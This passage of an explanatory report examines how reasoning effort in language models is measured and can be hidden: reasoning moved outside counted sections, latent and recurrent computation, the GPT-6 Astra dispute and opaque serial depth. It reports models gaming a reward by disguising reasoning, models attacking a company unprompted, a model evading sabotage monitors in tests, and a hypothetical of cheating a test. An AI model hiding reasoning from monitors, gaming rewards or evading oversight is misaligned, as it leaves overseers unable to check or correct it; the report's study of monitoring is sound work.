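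A cap on each reasoning section would probably have done little to stop this effort, because agents that exchange messages can pass on a partial result and continue from it in a new response. A cap on the total could have stopped it, but would have been hard to set in advance, because nobody could have known whether the Euler or the Navier–Stokes problem would need more tokens. If the agents on the Euler problem wrote at the same rate as those on Navier–Stokes, they used less than 1 billion tokens. A budget of 10 billion would then have been enough for the major result on Euler but not for the one on Navier–Stokes.

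## Reasoning written outside the counted section or in fewer words

A model's reasoning-token count can fall while the model still reasons in writing. The model may put its steps in the visible answer, code comments, a tool call or a file of notes, or it may write the same steps in fewer tokens. Moving the steps leaves the amount of computation about the same, while shortening them reduces it, though the result may be just as good.

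### Answering with the reasoning section skipped

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its response for it. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a reasoning section that was already closed and contained only a sentence stating that the thinking was finished. The model then wrote no reasoning tokens of its own, but it could still work through the problem in the visible answer.

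With no limit on length, skipping the reasoning section reduced total tokens by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1 on most benchmarks. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did about as well as with its normal reasoning. On most of the others, a single response was less accurate, but the gap closed when Ma and colleagues drew many samples and counted a problem as solved if any was correct.

They also compared the two methods under the same limit on total tokens, making the model give a final answer when it reached the limit. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, the model solved 51.3 per cent of the problems without the reasoning section and 28.9 per cent with it. At around 3,500 tokens, single responses were more accurate with the section. The low limit favours skipping the section, because a model that explores first may run out of tokens before it has an answer,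 so the result at that limit is weak evidence about the value of exploration. A cap on the reasoning section alone would not affect the direct solutions, because their reasoning count is zero.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, skipping the reasoning section hardly reduced the total number of tokens. Nearly all of the tokens must then have been in the visible answer, where a model can plan in prose before the code or in comments inside it. This text did not fully replace the reasoning section, since single responses were still more accurate with the section.

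Some of the success without a reasoning section comes from the weights, which were trained for long reasoning. On LiveCodeBench and two sets of competition mathematics problems, the model did much better without the section than a model with the same architecture but no such training. Some of the success also comes from easy problems, which need little reasoning. In *AdaptThink* (2025), the reasoning section improved a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on fewer than half of the problems in the four easiest of five difficulty levels.

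### Training that moves reasoning into the answer

Hybrid models use one set of weights with the reasoning section on or off, and they can still reason in the answer when it is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes Qwen3-8B leaving the section empty on a competition problem, then writing "wait" in its answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, calls this chain-of-thought leakage and treats it as a fault of style. A limit on reasoning tokens doesn't count the leaked reasoning.

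Training can greatly increase how much reasoning a model writes outside the counted section. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that train a model to decide when to reason by giving a higher reward for a correct answer without a reasoning section. The training software checks only how the response begins, so a model can close the section immediately, reason at length in the answer and still get the higher reward. An early version of one such model, AutoThink, averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024 in responses labelled as non-thinking, compared with 11,976 in responses labelled as thinking.

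To prevent this, Gan and colleagues set a separate limit on the length of the direct answer to each question. The limit is twice the average length of the solutions that follow the reasoning section in the model's ordinary responses. A correct direct answer within the limit earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and any direct answer over the limit loses 2, even if it is correct. A correct answer with a reasoning section earns 1. They argue that one limit for all questions works less well, because full reasoning about an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one. With their method, fewer than 10 per cent of the direct answers contained disguised reasoning on any benchmark.

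Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, measured how much accuracy depends on reasoning moved outside the counted section. They trained three hybrid models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, while the reasoning section was off. They then averaged each original model's hidden states at one layer, with reasoning on and with it off, and took the difference between the two averages. Shifting the original model's hidden states in the direction of this difference, with the reasoning section off, reproduced 92 to 110 per cent of the accuracy gain from the best training run.

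Conversely, they removed from the trained models the shift that training had caused along this direction. This removed 42 to 79 per cent of the gain in nine trained versions that had improved. Random directions had almost no effect. One of the three training methods used examples of written reasoning, so it's unsurprising that the model trained this way reasoned in its answers. But reinforcement learning also produced the shift, and about half of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on that shift. The experiments covered only competition mathematics, and a single direction may miss some of the reasoning that moved into the answers.

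This evidence comes from models that developers trained with the reasoning section turned off or rewarded for skipping it. An effort setting does not change the weights, so it may not have the same effect. Claude Fable 5.2's replies stay about the same length at lower effort, which suggests that its reasoning does not simply move into the reply.

Agents have more places to put their reasoning. A coding agent can save a plan to a file and read it back several turns later. The plan's tokens are output when the agent writes the file and input when the agent reads it, but they never appear in the reasoning section. The experiments above used single questions, so they don't show how often agents do this.

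### The same steps in fewer tokens

*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 report from Nous Research, which develops open-weight models, found that DeepSeek-R1-0528 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens on a 2023 competition problem, while GPT-OSS-120B used 268. The problem asks for the largest number of apples on any of six trees, given that the numbers form an arithmetic sequence, the largest is double the smallest, and the total is 990. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in clipped phrases with little formatting. It also checked its answer less, whereas DeepSeek's model continued for about 30 lines after reaching the answer, 220. The lower count therefore reflects both shorter wording and less checking, and the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

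Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models on puzzles with a known amount of work. Each puzzle describes several people, then lists statements that change the clothes, location or other attributes of everyone who meets certain conditions. The question is about one person at the end. A solver who follows only that person still has to check the conditions in every statement, but makes changes only when a statement applies. The workload is therefore

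W = conditions in all statements + changes in the statements that apply,

and the verbalization overhead is the number of generated tokens, including the answer, divided by W. Suppose a puzzle has 20 statements, each with two conditions and two changes, and five of them apply. W is then 40 + 10 = 50, and a response of 1,000 tokens has an overhead of 20 tokens per unit of work.

Averaged over the puzzles, the overhead ranged from 13.7 to 127.0, a ninefold difference. Neither extreme is a good example of compression. MiMo-7B-RL had the lowest overhead, but it solved 6 per cent of the puzzles and averaged almost exactly 2,048 tokens on both right and wrong answers, so an output limit probably cut it off. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 19 per cent and often repeated itself had the highest. Among the 13 models that solved at least half the puzzles, the overhead ranged from 19.8 for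 OpenAI's o3 to 53.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than a threefold difference.

Kaiser and colleagues found only a weak relation between overhead and model size. Five models with 32 billion parameters illustrate this:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle | Tokens per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | 48% | 3,980 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 4,383 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51% | 6,393 | 25.2 |
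| QwQ-32B | 50% | 8,168 | 39.6 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 35% | 11,060 | 69.3 |

QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B solved the same share of puzzles and do about the same computation per token, but QwQ-32B wrote nearly twice as much.

Within a family, size can matter more, as it did for Qwen3.5. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models had an overhead of 127.0 at 1.5 billion parameters, 35.4 at 7 billion and 25.2 at 32 billion. *When2Think* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Olmo-3 models. At a given size, the versions trained with reinforcement learning wrote more than those trained on examples.

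The workload is the minimum for an ideal solver, not a record of the steps a model took. A low overhead may mean that the model wrote each step briefly, skipped some steps or guessed. All 25 models used fewer tokens per unit of work on puzzles that required more work. For o3, overhead averaged 19.8 across puzzles, but total tokens divided by total work came to about 12. Some of the drop in tokens per unit of work could come from fixed-length text, such as a restatement of the question, which makes up a larger share of a short response.

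Step counts have the same problem as token counts. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) points out that two pieces of reasoning with the same number of steps can differ greatly in how much they explain. Some models did better with many short steps, others with fewer, more detailed ones. On hard programming tasks, most models' results fell sharply when their reasoning was only 10 per cent shorter, so not all wordy reasoning is padding.

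### Different tokenizers

Two models can also report different token counts for identical text because their tokenizers split it differently. One tokenizer may treat the number 412 as a single token, while another splits it into three digits. *OckBench* found only small differences in its comparison. Nous Research measured about 3 to 3.4 characters per token in open-weight models, so a passage of 3,100 characters would take about 910 to 1,030 tokens.

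These differences are too small to explain the range in overhead. When Kaiser and colleagues ranked the models by correct answers per character instead of per token, no model moved more than one place. The differences could still be larger for text full of numbers or symbols, so a token limit set for one tokenizer may need adjusting for another.

### What the reported count includes

Customers who can't see the full reasoning depend on the developer's token count. In mid-2025, Nous Research found that these counts were often unreliable. For Claude models, the reported count covered only the version of the reasoning that customers could see, which could be much shorter than the original. For some other models, the reported count for the reasoning was higher than the count for the whole response, which is impossible. Nous Research reached most models through OpenRouter, a service that passes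 requests to many developers, so OpenRouter may have introduced some of the errors.

Customers can detect summarized reasoning by comparing the length of the text they receive with the number of tokens billed. Open-weight models returned the usual 3 or so characters per billed token. Gemini models returned about 1, which suggests the reasoning was condensed. OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3, and the text did not get longer as the reasoning did, so customers were probably seeing only a summary.

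Nous Research therefore used all completion tokens, meaning the reasoning and the visible answer together, as its main measure of effort. When a reported reasoning count failed its checks and the text was unavailable, it used the estimate

reasoning tokens = completion tokens − answer characters / 3.1.

If a response has 2,000 completion tokens and its 620-character answer counts as 200 of them, the other 1,800 count as reasoning tokens. When the reasoning text was available, Nous Research divided the completion tokens between reasoning and answer in proportion to the number of characters in each.

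These findings describe the interfaces of mid-2025. OpenAI now promises an exact count, and Google lists reasoning and answer tokens separately. Customers can check that the parts don't exceed the total, but they can't recount the tokens in text the developer withholds.

### Counting every generated token

A count of everything the model generates would include reasoning written outside the counted section. AutoThink's non-thinking responses would count as 10,845 tokens, close to the count for its ordinary responses. For an agent, the total would include plans in tool calls and notes saved to files, but not filler tokens that a user puts in the prompt.

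The total token count does not account for reasoning compressed into fewer words. GPT-OSS-120B's solution to the apple problem is short even when all its parts are counted. Selecting among several solutions can further widen the gap between token counts and results. In Ma and colleagues' theorem-proving tests, Lean checked several direct solutions and kept one that passed. This matched the accuracy of ordinary reasoning with a quarter of the output tokens, so the total would indicate much less effort for the same result.

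Using the total token count also means that long answers count as deliberation. If a user asks a model to rename one variable in a long program and return the whole file, the model may write 30,000 tokens while making hardly any decisions. On another task, it could use 9,000 tokens looking for a way to cheat a test, then give a one-line answer. A limit of 10,000 total tokens would stop the harmless copying but allow the search for a cheat.

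The total token count also does not measure computation across models. Among the models that Kaiser and colleagues ran themselves, correct answers per token correlated only weakly (0.325) with correct answers per hour of processor time. Processor time depends on how efficiently the software runs as well as on the model, but the weak correlation still makes the total a poor guide to hardware use.

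One compromise, based on Gan and colleagues' limit, is to count the reasoning section plus any part of the answer beyond the usual length for that question. This would include AutoThink's disguised reasoning but exclude solutions of normal length. It requires ordinary responses to the same question for comparison, which are hard to obtain for an agent's long and varied tasks. It also assumes that the answers in those responses contain no reasoning.

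Recognizing deliberation by its wording is no easier. Liu and Honavar counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps", and found that the models differed in which ones they used most. With reasoning on, Qwen3 used words from its own list 19 times per 1,000 words, while MiniCPM used words from Qwen3's list only 5 times per 1,000 and favoured others, such as "suppose" and "hence". A detector built for one model could therefore miss most of the deliberation in another.

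## Reasoning in hidden states that are never written down

Even a count of every generated token misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Some newer designs let a network take extra steps between one token and the next, or pass results forward in a form that isn't text. Researchers call this latent reasoning. A model that relies on it can write less while reasoning as much as before, or more.

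A standard model has little room for reasoning in hidden states that are never written down. Later tokens can draw on its stored hidden states, as they do with filler, but only the chosen token returns from the last layer to the first. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the token as a narrow channel that carries at most log₂(vocabulary size) bits. The paper's model has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so the limit is 16.6 bits, while its last hidden state takes up 24,576 bits (1,536 numbers at 16 bits each).

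*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concludes that the longest chains of dependent steps in a standard transformer must pass through the written reasoning. A token limit therefore also limits those chains. Latent reasoning loosens this limit, and how much of that reasoning a token count misses depends on the model's design.

### Continuous chains of thought

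Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the hidden state from the model's last layer directly as the input at the next position, instead of choosing a token. This can repeat several times after the model reads the question and before it goes back to writing text. Each of these latent steps takes one forward pass, just as a token does, but a token count leaves them out.

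PonderLM-2, another design that Wang and colleagues discuss, alternates hidden states with ordinary tokens. This doubles the length of the sequence, so the network runs two forward passes' worth of computation for each token it writes.

Wang and colleagues consider a model easier to supervise if it still reasons in written tokens. Developers can train a model on examples of good written reasoning, but nobody can write out an example of a good hidden state.

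### Recurrent depth

A looped model runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. The unit of effort is a loop. A token count includes the token at the end but not the number of loops behind it. Leaving out attention, the computation is roughly

operations per token = 2 × (parameters used once + r × parameters in the looped layers),

where r is the number of loops.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model released in July 2026. Its 22 layers run twice, so each token goes through 44 layers, but the model stores weights for only 22. Raschka's longer essay, also published in Chinese as 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, puts about a quarter of the model's 3 billion parameters in the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, which don't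 loop. Looking up a token's numbers takes almost no computation, so if the two conversions have equal shares of those parameters, a token takes about 5.3 billion operations with one pass and 9.8 billion with two. A thousand tokens from this model then take as much computation as about 1,860 from the same network without the loop.

The number of loops can vary from token to token. Raschka explains that in a design called Mixture-of-Recursions, a trained router gives easy tokens one pass and harder ones two or more. Two responses of equal length from the same model can then take different amounts of computation, and a short response full of hard tokens could even take more than a long one full of easy tokens. Token counts would then be a less reliable measure of computation even for comparing responses from the same model, the one setting where they otherwise work well.

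More loops help up to a point. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to be worth adding. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* collects results from other groups. Saunshi and colleagues looped a four-layer network up to 12 times, and its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of its effective depth. On that pattern, going from 6 loops to 12 adds about as much accuracy as going from 1 to 2, but takes six times as much extra computation. Fu and colleagues found that an ordinary looped network with 318 million parameters got worse between 3 and 6 loops and collapsed at 9.

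Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters by Geiping and colleagues, has the highest loop count in the post. It averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 when answering. Larger and more recent models use far fewer. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses two. These figures are a rough guide, because most come from a summary that the post's author had an AI model write, and the author had not read most of the papers.

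### Full-bandwidth transformers

Wang and colleagues keep the written token and send the hidden state along with it. The input to the next forward pass is

(W₁ × last hidden state) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token embedding),

where the embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The token works as a set of valves that control how much of each part of the hidden state gets through.

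The model still writes one token per forward pass, and the two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1 per cent to the computation. In a speed test, generation slowed from 214 to 209 tokens per second. The token is therefore still the unit of effort, and a token count includes every step, but it doesn't measure how much information each step passes to the next.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters and ran the same weights with the feedback off and on. The table gives the share of problems solved after instruction tuning. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, where a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

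| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Standard model, same data | Standard model, 2.5 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

Turning the feedback on improved every score, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The largest gain is only 18 of 500 problems, so chance may explain part of it. The new design also had an advantage over the standard model trained on the same data, because it used 1.5 times as much computation in training. Still, the gains from turning the feedback on required almost no extra computation per token.

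The feedback saved few written tokens. Before instruction tuning, it shortened the average response from 242 to 235 tokens on GSM8K, from 620 to 607 on MATH-500 and from 84 to 78 on MBPP, but lengthened it from 132 to 138 on HumanEval. The savings were clearer when the prompt contained no worked examples. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, one model set up the long division and wrote more than 300 tokens with the feedback off. With the feedback on, it wrote 0.274 without the long division and answered 4.

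Much of this brevity disappeared after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the tuning examples were written by ordinary models and spelled out every step. If so, training on the model's own responses might preserve the shorter style, but they haven't tested this. They also acknowledge that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor, because more computation can happen between written steps.

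### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These designs were mostly a research topic until 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That day a report in The Information, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, described a technique that had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" means reasoning that a model does in a form people can't reliably read.

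According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the report, if accurate, could describe "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

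Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and blamed the alarm on confused reporting. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to his statement. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would effectively confirm the recurrence. Neither account gives a number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four.

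Greenblatt replied that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether Astra could run with many more loops after little or no further training, and whether it would then perform better. Research on smaller models has had mixed results. Huginn could use more loops than it usually had in training, but the network that Fu and colleagues tested could not.

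Raschka thought the alarm was misplaced because looping only adds computation before each token, as extra layers would, and doesn't suppress written reasoning. A looped model might need fewer reasoning tokens, but so might any larger model. Within OpenAI's previous family, GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, according to 华尔街见闻, and nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer. Raschka's preferred explanation for shorter reasoning is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so backtracks less.

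That argument holds for a model with a fixed number of loops. The forum post also says that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one of the same depth, but adds that an ordinary model's depth is fixed once training ends. Developers could train a looped model cheaply with few loops and increase the number later. How much this matters depends on whether the extra loops improve the results, the question Greenblatt had asked.

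Another reply was that written reasoning was becoming less reliable anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already called it a fragile opportunity in 2025. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI was less and less able to rely on it, and gave three reasons, none of which requires looping. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any down, which he attributed to better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text).

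OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar decline. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests where OpenAI asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes do so without the monitors noticing. The card's section on training does not mention looping.

Pachocki's reasons make it less likely that looping alone weakened monitoring, but looping may still have contributed. Extra loops would also help a model do more without written reasoning, so their effect could look just like that of better pretraining. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version that had the same training but no loops. Written reasoning is fragile, and if monitoring is already getting weaker, developers have more reason to avoid anything that might weaken it further, including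 looping.

### What Astra's token use can show

OpenAI's system card compares Astra's token use with Sol's in tests of hacking ability, but describes the difference in words rather than numbers. One test used software flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than Sol did and used far fewer output tokens. On ExploitBench, an older public test, Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead.

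Astra wrote fewer tokens than Sol on the newer flaws and got further towards the objective. Using token counts to rank how hard the two models optimized would put them in the wrong order, however many loops Astra uses. The same mistake would arise if Astra had no loops and were just better trained, as it did with the models in *OckBench*.

Token counts can't show whether Astra did less computation or did more of it without writing it down. Suppose Sol writes 10,000 tokens on a task and Astra writes 4,000. If each token takes both models the same computation, Astra used 60 per cent less. If an Astra token takes 2.5 times as much, the totals are equal, and if it takes four times as much, Astra used 60 per cent more. Knowing the number of loops wouldn't be enough to compare the models' computation per token, because OpenAI doesn't publish either model's size or the share of Astra's layers that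 loop, if any do.

Within Astra, the token count could still track computation if every token gets the same number of loops. A response with twice as many tokens would then take about twice the computation, as in a standard model. If the number of loops varies by token or by effort setting, a lower effort level could reduce the tokens without reducing the computation in proportion. OpenAI could help outsiders check this by publishing the average number of loops per token at each effort level, along with the token counts.

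### Counting loops and latent steps

Developers can count latent reasoning because the software that runs the model controls each loop and latent step, and can record them as easily as tokens. They could, for example, count full passes through the layers. The models in the table all do about the same amount of computation, apart from small extras.

| Design | What the model does | Reasoning tokens | Full passes |
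|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Writes 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Continuous chain of thought | Takes 900 latent steps, then writes 100 tokens | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recurrent depth, all layers run four times | Writes 250 tokens | 250 | 1,000 |
| Full-bandwidth | Writes 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If only part of the network loops, the number of passes still tracks computation as long as each loop is counted as a fraction of a pass. In a model that loops half its layers four times, for example, each token takes 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 passes.

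Equal computation doesn't mean equal progress, though. A token gives the model a new position, with a stored record that all later tokens can use, and it can be part of a call to an outside tool. A loop only refines the work at one position. Evidence on looped models suggests that each additional loop helps less, and later loops may even make results worse. The forum post also mentions a paper in which running a block of layers twice doubled the block's computation but helped only about as much as having 1.38 times the parameters.

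Wang and colleagues fed hidden states back through a model for as many as 1,000 passes over the same text, though its training had used at most three. The hidden states stayed stable, but they and the model's predictions hardly changed after about three passes. Counting all 1,000 passes would therefore greatly overstate how much computation affected the predictions.

Counting passes can also lead to the opposite error, because it doesn't measure how much information each pass transmits. Turning on the feedback in a full-bandwidth transformer raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.6 points without changing the number of passes per token. The same problem can arise in a looped model if the first loop at one token can use what the last loop produced at earlier tokens. Hidden reasoning can then continue from token to token, so a small number of loops per token no longer keeps it short.

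Hidden steps are also harder to test, because researchers can't simply delete or replace them as they can with written reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect whether a value from early in a text was present in the first layer's input at the end of the text. Without feedback, the classifiers did little better than chance. With it, they were right 99.6 per cent of the time on one task and always right on another. But Wang and colleagues caution that a model may hold information without using it. To show that hidden steps are used for search, researchers would have to change the hidden states and check whether the answer changes, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler tokens.

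Anyone can verify the number of loops in an open-weight model by running it. Auditors may also be able to reconstruct hidden feedback from a saved response. Wang and colleagues tried this on four mathematics responses averaging 420 tokens. Three passes over the finished text rebuilt the stored states closely enough to give the same most likely next token 99.88 per cent of the time. An auditor would need the weights and the complete text, including any reasoning the developer normally withholds.

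Customers of a closed model have neither. They could time the responses, since more loops take longer, but larger models and busy servers also slow responses. A full-bandwidth design would be almost impossible to detect this way, because it slows generation by only about 2 per cent.

Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. Enforcing a limit on total computation would require more, because a developer could raise the number of loops after an inspection without changing the weights or the reported token count. The auditor would need continuing access to logs from the system that serves customers, including the number of loops used for each response.

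## Measuring the computation between written tokens

Counting full passes treats a pass through 26 layers and a pass through 62 as the same amount of computation. Counting layers isn't much better, because people disagree about what a layer is. A normalization step might count as one, and an attention layer might need to count for more than a simpler one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows a solution from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. It breaks a network into elementary operations, then counts how many must happen one after another before the model writes something a person can read.

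### Circuit depth

A circuit is a diagram of a calculation, made up of gates that each perform one operation and pass on the result. Here a gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller, or apply a simple function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions, but the depth is three because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. With a separate processor for every gate, depth alone would determine how long the calculation takes.

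Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Neurons in the hidden layers then apply the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

- The first hidden layer needs one multiplication and one ReLU, which makes 2 steps.
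- The second needs one multiplication, two rounds of addition to combine four products, and one ReLU, which makes 4.
- The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition, which makes 3.

The network performs 47 operations in total, but its depth, the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before, is 9. If both hidden layers had 1,024 neurons, each large sum would take ten rounds instead of two. The depth would rise to 25 and the number of operations to about 2.1 million. Adding four more hidden layers of four neurons to the original network would also give a depth of 25, but with only 175 operations.

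The same function can have many circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of its shallowest circuit. They exclude circuits that are enormous compared with the network, because a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make any function look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so they instead calculate the depth of one natural circuit, which gives an upper bound.

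Depth matters for optimization because search often needs many steps in sequence. If some widely believed conjectures are true, a computer working step by step can fairly quickly solve some problems that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain effects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

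### From circuit depth to opaque serial depth

Researchers apply this to a language model by marking the points in the calculation that people can interpret. These always include the prompt and the visible answer, and in a standard model they also include every reasoning token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through any of these points. Since every written token ends a path, a standard model's opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass, however many tokens it writes.

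Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight Google models, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of that increase comes from having 2.4 times as many layers. It is also nearly five times as wide, but this adds only about two rounds to each sum across its width. The length of the text matters even less. For the 1B model the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 steps.

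These calculations can take several hours per model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does them in seconds, though it misses some shortcuts and gives bounds about 28 per cent higher.

### How depth grows in different architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also compare how quickly depth grows in different designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text, D the width of the network, and T_cot the number of reasoning steps. O(…) means that depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. The last column evaluates the expression for a network with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, a text of 131,072 tokens, and 1,000 reasoning steps. These values leave out the constant factors, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

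| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 1,800 |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | 1.7 million |
| Continuous latent chain | O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D)) | 1.8 million |
| Persistent hidden memory | No bound from L, T and D | – |

In a standard transformer, attention sums information from all earlier tokens, which takes about log T rounds of addition for a text of T tokens. A recurrent network updates a hidden state at each token and passes it to the next, so a path of computation can run through all T tokens in turn. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to the length of the standard transformer's longest path but roughly doubles the recurrent network's.

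A continuous latent chain feeds hidden states back into the model in place of tokens, so each reasoning step adds the depth of a forward pass to the computation between written tokens. Memory that keeps hidden states between conversations removes the bound on this depth, because the model can read an old state, work on it further, store the result and repeat this for as long as people use the system.

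### What counts as interpretable

The measured depth of computation can depend almost entirely on which points researchers mark as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, passing both tokens and hidden vectors from one step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth of 608,016 if nobody can interpret what passes between steps, and 23,571 if people can. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The higher figure assumes all 48 steps, though the model normally stops after 12 to 16.

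To find out which figure was more accurate, Engels and colleagues limited the hidden vectors to information about the eight most probable tokens at each position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Performance also held up when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, most of which were guesses at the final text or close to it. They take this as evidence for the lower figure, but warn that it depends on how this model was built and trained.

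Such experiments need a finished model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training one. Their November paper, from Redwood Research, counts written outputs as interpretable under three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
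- The developer hasn't added outputs without that origin, such as invented symbols, hidden vectors or blends of several tokens.
- The developer hasn't changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example as a code for its hidden states.

They add that training must not send error signals from later steps back through the tokens, because this would shape the tokens to suit the network, regardless of what the tokens mean to people. Under these rules, DiffusionGemma counts as a deep model because its hidden vectors were never text. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for interpreting such vectors can fully replace written reasoning, especially in larger models.

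Ordinary training doesn't change the depth. Reinforcement learning, even with a severe length penalty, adjusts the weights but doesn't add layers or change where the tokens come from, so the depth stays the same even if the reasoning becomes unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how readable the reasoning will be.

Supplementing a token count with the model's depth still leaves a large gap. Developers can train a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps. The token count then falls while the depth stays the same, so neither number shows that the model is still doing those steps.

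One remedy is to reword the reasoning as the model writes it and check whether the results get worse. If they do, the model might be relying on something in the text that people can't see, though rewording can also worsen results for harmless reasons. Sheffield and colleagues discuss this test but leave it out of their definition because it also needs a trained model.

### The depth of current models

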